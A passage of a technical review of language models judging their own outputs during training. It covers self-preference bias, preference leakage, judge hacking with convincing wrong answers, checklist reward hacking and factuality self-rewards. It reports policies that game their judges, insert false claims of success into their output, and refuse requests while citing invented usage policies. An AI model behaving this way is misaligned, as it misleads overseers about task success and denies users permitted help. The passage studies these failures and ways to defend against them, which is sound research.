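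The 89.6% figure is a share of votes for inferior answers, while Ansari and colleagues compared several judges' rankings of the same answer, so it does not mean that nine-tenths of the gap in the medical study is also an illusion. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, which would look like favoritism if the model was weak and like bias against its own answer if it was strong. Guessing could therefore explain the small gap for Qwen 3.8 27B, but it would have reduced the gap for Claude Opus 5.

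Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when they removed the models' writing from the test. Each of ten models picked 20 story elements, such as a character or an event, from a fixed list of 200. All ten then rated the selections on a 7-point scale without knowing who had made them. Seven rated their own selections higher on average, but the models with the highest-rated selections also got high marks from other judges. The remaining bias was 0.003 points after Chae and colleagues accounted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave one of two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time.

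Together, these studies suggest that older estimates often overstated self-preference, but that some current models are substantially biased toward their own text.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared errors

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognize it. In their experiments, models that were better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Pombal and colleagues found a similar association in 2026.

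Telling a judge who wrote something can change the score it gives. In a further experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale compared with the "other" label, while the real author made no significant difference. When the models rated research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

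Ansari and colleagues found instead that showing judges the real model names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same questions. A model may not recognise a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, whereas the label "your own" is explicit. In any case, the medical judges showed nearly all of their bias without being told who wrote each answer.

Another explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, and text with high probabilities has low perplexity, meaning it is predictable to the model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that judges rate such text higher, and a model's own text is among the most predictable to it. Awuni and colleagues tested this across model families and found that a judge typically gave each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers.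 When they added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This correlation may have other causes, since models in a family also share formatting habits and standards for a good answer. Pombal and colleagues found only a weak link between perplexity and self-preference.

Chae and colleagues consider their blind experiment evidence against familiarity as a cause of self-preference, because a model's usual choices should also seem familiar to it. But every judge read sentences from the same fixed list, which removed the differences in wording that a perplexity effect would depend on. The result could equally mean that familiar wording is the main cause.

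A judge can also approve its model's wrong answers because it would make the same mistakes. If it wrongly rates a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will accept that claim from any model, including its own. Roytburg and colleagues' subtraction removes most of this effect, since the substitute answer is also wrong. In one check they used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's model, and their conclusions did not change, so shared errors do not explain the remaining bias. In training, however, if a policy's judge accepts a false claim, the update reinforces it whether or not the judge would also have accepted it from another model.

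### Favoring related models

Judges also favour answers from models in their own family. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, though that average includes each judge's own answer. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, collected 1.29 million scores for image captions from 12 models that can read images. After adjusting for how harshly each judge scored and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some related models, such as those in the LLaVA family, also favoured each other's captions.

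Preference leakage is the extra credit that a judge gives to a model trained on the judge's own output. To measure it, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then asked the three original models to judge the resulting "student" models against each other.

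Leakage is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds the average of its win rates with each teacher in the pair as judge. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher judging and 40% with the other, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. Leakage averaged 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini but was close to zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student, Qwen2.5-14B.

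Leakage also occurred with less closely related judges. It was 8.9% when other models from the same generations of GPT and Gemini did the judging, and 2.8% with older generations. Closed judges such as GPT-4o can therefore favor models trained on their output, including models from other companies. A team may not know that this applies to its model, because developers often don't disclose the sources of their training data.

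When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, about the same as guessing. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This suggests that familiar style can bias a judge even when it cannot tell which model wrote the text.

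### What the bias does in training

Most of these studies compare answers from different models. In self-judging, all the answers to a prompt usually come from the same policy, so a bonus for being its own work goes to every answer. Suppose the judge's score for answer $i$ is its true quality $q_i$ plus a bonus $b_i$. When the judge chooses between two answers to make a preference pair for DPO, its choice depends on

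$$(q_1 - q_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

If the bonuses are equal, they cancel and the better answer wins. In GRPO, the advantage becomes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{(q_i - \bar{q}) + (b_i - \bar{b})}{\operatorname{std}(q + b)}$$

where a bar marks the group's average. An equal bonus drops out here too, just as a uniform change in a judge's severity does. The same holds for a label such as "your own answer", if it adds the same amount to every score.

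The bonus harms training when it differs between answers. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 7, 5, 5 and 3. Without a bonus, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the worst answer gets a bonus of 3 because it is written in the style the judge favours, the scores become 7, 5, 5 and 6, and the advantages become +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.30. Training then makes the worst answer more likely and the two middle answers less likely.

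Familiarity would create this kind of uneven bonus, since a policy finds some of its own answers more predictable than others. As a simplified case, suppose a frozen copy of the starting policy is the judge, and its bonus is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible policy, from which DPO starts, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

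Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the original probabilities are squared, so if one of two equally good answers was ten times as likely as the other, it becomes a hundred times as likely. The policy would produce less varied answers and repeat its usual ones more often, including its usual mistakes.

How much this algebra matters in practice depends on how uneven the bonus is, and some measurements suggest that it varies. When a judge's own answer was twice as long as usual, its self-preference was 0.54 positions weaker in the medical study but 0.24 to 0.33 positions stronger in the simulated consultations. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. A policy trained on such a judge's scores might therefore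 improve its tone more than its accuracy.

Li and colleagues come closest to testing the argument in training. Leakage was 23.6% when the student copied GPT-4o's and Gemini's writing, but 5.2% when the two models only chose between two sampled answers and the student learned from their choices through DPO. That fits the idea that much of the bias cancels when a judge only chooses between answers. But the student also had far less of the teacher's style to learn from, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from cancellation. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task, but they leave testing this to future work.

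Even an equal bonus can cause trouble in some training setups:

- If the judge compares the policy's answers with another model's, only the policy's answers get the bonus. The policy's own weak answers can then become the winners in preference pairs.
- If a team keeps every answer above a fixed score, the bonus lets more bad answers through.
- If scores have a maximum, the bonus can hide real differences. With a bonus of 1, answers worth 4.6 and 4.2 out of 5 would both score 5.

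### Hiding authorship and adding judges

Removing names from answers is easy, and the experiments with "own" and "other" labels suggest that a grading prompt should not tell a model that it is reading its own work. But the judges in Ansari and colleagues' main experiment saw no names and still favored their own answers, so most of the bias remains when names are hidden.

Rewriting the answers removes more clues, but the results are inconsistent. It roughly halved leakage between GPT and Gemini. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, on pairs that people had labeled, GPT-4's bias towards its students was 17.8 points. Paraphrasing the answers raised it to 18.7, asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered it to 15.6, and correcting the scores with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. Rewriting can also change an answer's quality, and during training it would add another model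 call for every answer.

Other evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is also mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after their correction, with Qwen models often becoming more biased. Yang and colleagues had more success with a different grading procedure. Their judges chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen in the most categories won. Compared with scoring each answer on its own, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among models with a large bias.

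Using several judges helps more reliably. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different families, which reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on the instruction-following test, without lowering accuracy. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Still, in Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the mix of families changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons relative to a balanced panel.

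A panel of judge models cannot correct a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example. Language models rated samples of other models' behaviour, and their ratings tended to match how those models described themselves. Ratings from people who read the same samples did not. Judges from several model families can also accept the same wrong answer.

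Using a panel of outside models also gives up much of the independence that makes self-judging attractive. A cheaper compromise is to use the policy's own base for the training rewards and a different model family for the final evaluation. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving a model family for evaluation, but warns that overlapping training data may still leave some bias.

Where human ratings are available, a small reward model trained on them can be a better choice than a panel of prompted judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained three such models on 1,920 pieces of human-rated feedback. The models' scores correlated at 0.43 with new human ratings of how constructive the feedback was, compared with 0.38 for a panel of prompted judges.

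## What happens when a model is trained to please its own judgement

Researchers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers. During training, however, the policy keeps writing new answers, and more of them resemble those the judge has accepted. If some of the accepted answers were wrong, the judge's error rate can rise even though the judge hasn't changed.

Suppose a policy can't solve a problem and writes four wrong answers. The judge correctly rejects three but accepts the fourth because its working looks tidy, so it is right 75% of the time on these answers. A check against the ground truth would give every answer 0, and GRPO would learn nothing from the problem. The judge's rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which give the tidy wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the entire training signal comes from the judge's one mistake. After enough updates, most of the policy's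 answers will resemble the fourth one, and the same judge will be wrong about nearly all of them.

Judges that perform similarly on a fixed test can also have different effects in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned answer-only and thinking judges to imitate the ratings of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The two kinds performed fairly similarly on held-out answers. But models trained with the answer-only judges quickly learned to exploit them, and gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the models' answers fell while their rewards rose. Models trained with the thinking judges received high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, but they had learned to refuse a request, cite an invented usage policy and then declare the refusal appropriate.

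### Qwen3-4B as its own judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when the same model is both judge and policy. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then scored each from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. Zhou paired passing answers with failing answers to the same problem, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the cycle once. A separate program compared final answers with the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used its results.

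Qwen3-4B solves most GSM8K problems when it can reason at length, which would leave few wrong answers to study. Zhou therefore switched off its reasoning mode and asked for a short structured answer, which kept accuracy at about 20%.

On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't change significantly.

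The pass rate could have risen because training made the judge more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original model grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later wrong answers it accepted were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the earlier ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

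Zhou also ran a control with the same data and algorithm, but picked the winning answers by exact match with the correct answer. The gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. In the matching run, where the judge picked the winners, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's labels, not from DPO. The flat accuracy is less surprising, since even perfect labels raised this policy's accuracy by only 3 points.

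### How large the gap can get

The difference between the pass rate and accuracy depends on two kinds of mistake. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts) and $m$ its false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The answers that pass are the right ones that the judge doesn't reject plus the wrong ones that it accepts:

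$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a\,m$$

Zhou measured an accuracy of 0.209, a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of 0.036 before training. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. In one of the three runs, training raised the false-positive rate to 0.906 and left the false-negative rate at about 0.035. Combining these rates with the average final accuracy of 0.202 gives a gap of 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735.

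A pass also became less informative. By the same figures, about 28% of passing answers were correct before training and about 21% afterwards, hardly more than the 20% among all answers.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects no right ones ($f=1$ and $m=0$). It then equals $1-a$, which is 0.791 at the starting accuracy. This ceiling follows from the definitions, because no pass rate can exceed 100%, so it isn't evidence for any theory of judging. Two rounds of training brought the gap to 93% of the ceiling, which is informative because the definitions don't guarantee it.

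| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K variant, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

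In a single run with reasoning on, the gap was small mainly because the policy made few mistakes. The judge still accepted more than half of those mistakes, so a small gap doesn't show that a judge is reliable. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true, and Zhou found no reward hacking.

A strict judge also limits the damage. Llama 3.1 8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and training inflated its pass rate less. Zhou suggests multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate before training, as a warning of how much the policy could exploit the judge. This score ranked the tested settings correctly by severity.

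### Mistakes that convince other judges

Self-preference could explain why Qwen3-4B accepted its own mistakes. Zhou had other models grade the same answers to see whether they would accept the mistakes too. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
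| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers after the training, although only Qwen3-4B had taken part in it. Even a panel that required all three families to agree passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run. Averaged across the three runs, the panel's rate rose from 44% to 65%. Self-preference can't explain the increases for Gemma and Llama, because they were not grading their own answers. The effect on them was uneven, though. Llama's rate rose by only 9 points in this run, and Gemma was already accepting three-quarters of the wrong answers before training.

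Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and two judges each accept 90% of those, but only 10% of the rest. Each judge accepts 50% of the wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same wrong answer 25% of the time, but here they do so 41% of the time. If training makes all the wrong answers look plausible, this rate rises to 81%.

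The measured overlap was weaker than in this example. The panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, and Zhou estimates that the number would have been about 497 if the members' mistakes were unrelated. So the panel failed mostly because each member accepted many wrong answers, and only partly because they tended to accept the same ones.

Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in that training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

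### Making the judge answer first

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a convincing mistake from a similar experiment. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B accepted the answer. If the judge had first calculated the total of 41 itself, it would only have had to compare the two totals to find the mistake.

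Zhou tried several ways of getting Qwen3-4B to do this. The simplest was to tell the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing the two, and counted a pass only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer worked about equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of the right answers.

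If the judge's own solution doesn't depend on the policy's answer, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7% for Qwen3-4B when it solved them as a judge. The simple instruction produced a false-positive rate ten times that limit, so the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's supposed recalculation.

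A judge that answers first grades the policy against its own answer. That worked well here because the judge was much better at the problems than the policy, although they were the same model. With its reasoning suppressed, the policy solved only about a fifth of them. In ordinary self-judging, the policy can usually reason as well as the judge, so the judge will probably fail on many of the same problems.

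Zhou also used this kind of judge, with the policy's answer hidden, to provide the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, so the method prevented reward hacking in this experiment. However, the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed essentially flat.

Solving a problem before judging answers to it may not help a judge that usually gets the problem wrong. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each programming task and compared the chosen programs' pass rate with their results on hidden tests. Having the judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

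*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same limit with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions to a programming task over 12 rounds, and the highest-scoring solutions guided the next round. Half of each score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. In two runs on a task of merging ranges of numbers, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions were wrong but scored at least 0.8. The judge had described the faulty line accurately and praised it. When the judge had to write its own solution first, the number of wrong solutions with such high scores fell to zero in both runs.

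On a second task, parsing durations from text, having the judge answer first made the results worse. The number of wrong solutions with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. In one run, the final solutions passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution.

A team can check for this problem with little effort by asking the judge to solve a few tasks that have known answers. Neither Opus 4.8 nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the second task in three attempts. On the first task, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in only one, so Opus could easily have committed to a wrong solution there too. As an ordinary judge, Haiku wrongly accepted only 4 of 96 solutions.

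Gozel also examined 24 default grading setups in widely used evaluation software, excluding those for subjective tasks. None required the judge to commit to an answer first. Nine instructed it to work through the problem with the answer already visible, the instruction that had failed in Zhou's experiment.

The remedy also needs an answer that a program can check for a match, such as a number. Two good essays on the same subject can differ completely, so a judge that wrote its own essay first would have nothing definite to compare. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

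### How often self-judging fails

Chance also affects whether a run goes wrong. Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B, changing only the random seed. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed at about 24%. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise.

Wang tested GRPO instead of DPO, keeping the judges frozen and having the policies write out their working. The table shows results for a policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B after 150 training steps.

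| Source of reward | Test answers the judge accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B judge | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

With the first judge, which had the same base as the policy, the policy's accuracy fell by 18 points. The judge's weakness probably mattered more than the shared base, because accuracy fell almost as much with the Llama judge and less with larger Qwen judges. None of Wang's 12 combinations of judge and policy produced a clear improvement. Training on correct answers improved the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by about 5 points but did not clearly improve a smaller one.

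Self-judging has also produced large gains before failing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used the same weights to solve GSM8K problems and to judge the solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did with rewards based on the correct answers. The model could probably already solve most of these problems, and the training taught it to do so consistently.

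When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the rewards from four different models didn't prevent the collapse. Including the correct answer in 1% of the judge's prompts largely prevented it, which suggests that a small amount of ground truth can help a lot.

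### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Checking the answer to a word problem often takes about as much work as solving it. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that are easier to check than to solve. Their method is also known as RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward). One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking (7 × 3) − 2 takes one short calculation.

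A frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B judged a policy that started from the same model. The judge saw only the text inside the answer tags, so the policy couldn't raise its score with a persuasive explanation. Even so, the policy learned to exploit three of the four grading prompts. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

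This is the best evidence here that a model can usefully judge itself, but the success depended on the wording of the prompt. Simonds and colleagues used a program to identify which prompts the policy had exploited. Without such a program, a team would have had trouble telling the safe prompt from the other three.

The model also trained on integration problems that it generated itself, and it judged its own answers. Its score on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, rose by 8 points to 43%, just above GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, so 8 points is less than two problems. On a simpler set of integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of the wrong answers. That rate rose slowly during training, but the policy kept improving.

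GPT-4o was a more effective judge. With its rewards, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model rose from 50% to 67% on the exam, although GPT-4o's own score was lower than the model's starting score. Evidently, a judge can be used to train a model to solve problems that the judge can't reliably solve, provided it can check the answers.

### Checklists and self-praise

Dividing a judgment into a checklist makes each decision simpler, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with such checklists. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, in others. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6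 all rejected it.

With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Its typical mistakes were to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

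The checklists themselves were a second problem, which the strong judge didn't solve. On medical questions, the three outside models preferred the trained policy's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding claims, some of them false.

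A similar loss of quality could have gone undetected in the medical results from *Grad2Reward*, because the final grader also followed a checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison relies on language models too, so doctors might weigh completeness against accuracy differently.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how much less likely it was to give those answers without the checklist. The difference shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria unprompted, and it closely tracked the outside panel's reward. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, as the panel's reward stopped rising, while the judge's own reward kept going up.

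Some policies learn to include claims of success in their output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that predicts a computer system's response to an action, such as the text that appears after a command. A judge scored the predictions, and the policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into them. The team then checked some predictions with a program, required an exact match wherever only one output was possible, and hid the policy's reasoning from the judge.

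Another option is to give the judge information that the policy lacks. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gave a frozen judge the source passage behind each question but withheld it from the policy. The policy also improved on mathematics and science tests unrelated to the passages.

### A reward that stayed below accuracy

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tried to make the judge's scores match the actual chance of being right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge of about 27 billion parameters that reads the problem and the answer and gives a probability $p$ that the answer is correct. The method averages $p$ over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusts it:

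$$r = \sigma\!\left(k \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The fitted values were $k = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, which mostly shift the probabilities down. A raw probability of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71, and 50% becomes 0.36.

The paper's abstract mentions calibration with about a hundred labels, but for the training runs Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two numbers on 1,024 answers to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with each answer labeled right or wrong. Four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, wrote the answers. The judge was never given a correct answer during training, but the method depended on ground truth beforehand.

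The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, the opposite of what happened with Qwen3-4B as its own judge. Accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the correct answers and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards.

Calibration alone probably doesn't explain this success. The adjustment changes the size of the rewards but never their order, so it can't correct a judge that scores a wrong answer above a right one. This judge scored the right answer higher about 96% of the time. The policy was also right more often than not from the start, which left less room for a gap. The judge was about 16 times as large as the policy and came from a different base, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can judge itself this well.

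The calibration also failed on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy of the policy only on problems that it usually got wrong. The judge's average reward on these problems was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the correct answers, a difference too small to be conclusive from one run of each. The share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy didn't seem to be exploiting the judge during those 50 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge with about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems, which would again require knowing which answers are right.

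## How a model scores the truth of its own statements

A judge can check a sum by redoing it, but to check where a chemist was born without looking it up, it must have learned that fact in pretraining. To score factual answers without outside sources, researchers measure the model's confidence in each statement and use it as a stand-in for truth. They can ask the model whether a statement is true, or have it answer the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

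### Asking whether a statement is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked base models with up to 52 billion parameters whether their own answers were true. The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. A second prompt repeats the question, gives the model's answer as the "proposed answer", and offers two options, (A) for true and (B) for false. The probability the model assigns to (A) is called p(True).

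Using p(True) as a reward assumes that the model can recognize true statements, even if it doesn't reliably write them. It also helps if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements scored at 0.8 are true.

Both assumptions held up fairly well for the largest model. Answers with a p(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and the scores were reasonably calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples. Without examples, calibration was poor and most scores were close to 0.5. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. A model's own mistakes are harder to catch, probably because it already rated them plausible enough to write.

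The model judged answers better when the prompt also listed five of its own answers to the same question. In one example, the question asked for the third US president. The list included Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the model had to judge the answer "James Monroe". Such a list roughly indicates how often the model gives each answer. It helped more with short factual answers than with code and mathematics.

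Later training can distort these probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained on human preferences and found it badly calibrated, since reinforcement learning concentrates probability on outputs that earned rewards. Flattening the model's probabilities by a fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. A policy that judges itself throughout training might need repeated corrections, while a frozen copy would keep its original calibration.

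### Sampling answers and measuring agreement

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used agreement between repeated answers instead. Their method, FactTune, begins by having GPT-3.5 split a text into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. One of their examples is a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma that gives his birth year as 1951. GPT-3.5 turns that claim into a question about when he was born, and LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first Llama family, answers it 20 times. The researchers group matching answers, and the largest group's share becomes the claim's score. The text's score is the average over its $N$ claims:

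$$S(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max_b n_{i,b}}{20}$$

Here $n_{i,b}$ is the number of answers to question $i$ that fall into group $b$. If 14 of the 20 answers give the same year, the claim scores 0.7.

The method assumes that a model answers consistently when it has learned a fact and varies its answers when it has not. A mistake that the model makes every time therefore gets a perfect score. The questions also have to be precise. If the question is only "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might split its answers between the cello and basketball, and the low agreement would not show whether it has learned which instrument he plays.

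Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that the score also ignores the claim itself. Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955. If 14 of the 20 answers give that year, the false claim that he was born in 1951 still scores 0.7, the same as the correct year. The score measures how well the model knows the subject of a claim, so training on it may mainly steer the policy towards subjects it knows. P(True), by contrast, is computed from the claim itself.

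Tian and colleagues made preference pairs from these scores and trained on them with DPO. For comparison, they trained other models on pairs scored with FActScore, a tool that checks each atomic claim against Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct claims, also measured with FActScore.

| Model and task | Before DPO | Agreement as reward | Wikipedia as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, biographies | 56.8 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
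| LLaMA-7B, medical questions | 63.0 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 70.1 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical questions | 63.5 | 70.4 | 78.3 |

Agreement worked nearly as well as Wikipedia on biographies but much less well on medicine. Part of the improvement came from making fewer claims. In LLaMA-7B's biographies, the average number of wrong claims fell from 12.2 to 2.9, but correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6. With Wikipedia as the reward, correct claims rose slightly, to 14.8. The Llama 2 results also don't strictly show a model judging itself, because LLaMA-7B supplied the repeated answers in every experiment.

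### Self-Alignment for Factuality, step by step

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, returned to p(True). They argued that agreement depends on what a model tends to write, which may not reflect what it knows, and that asking the model directly could reveal more. To train a model to write biographies, they proceed as follows:

1. The model writes 30 biographies of the same person, following a prompt with five examples.
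2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into atomic claims.
3. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question that the claim answers.
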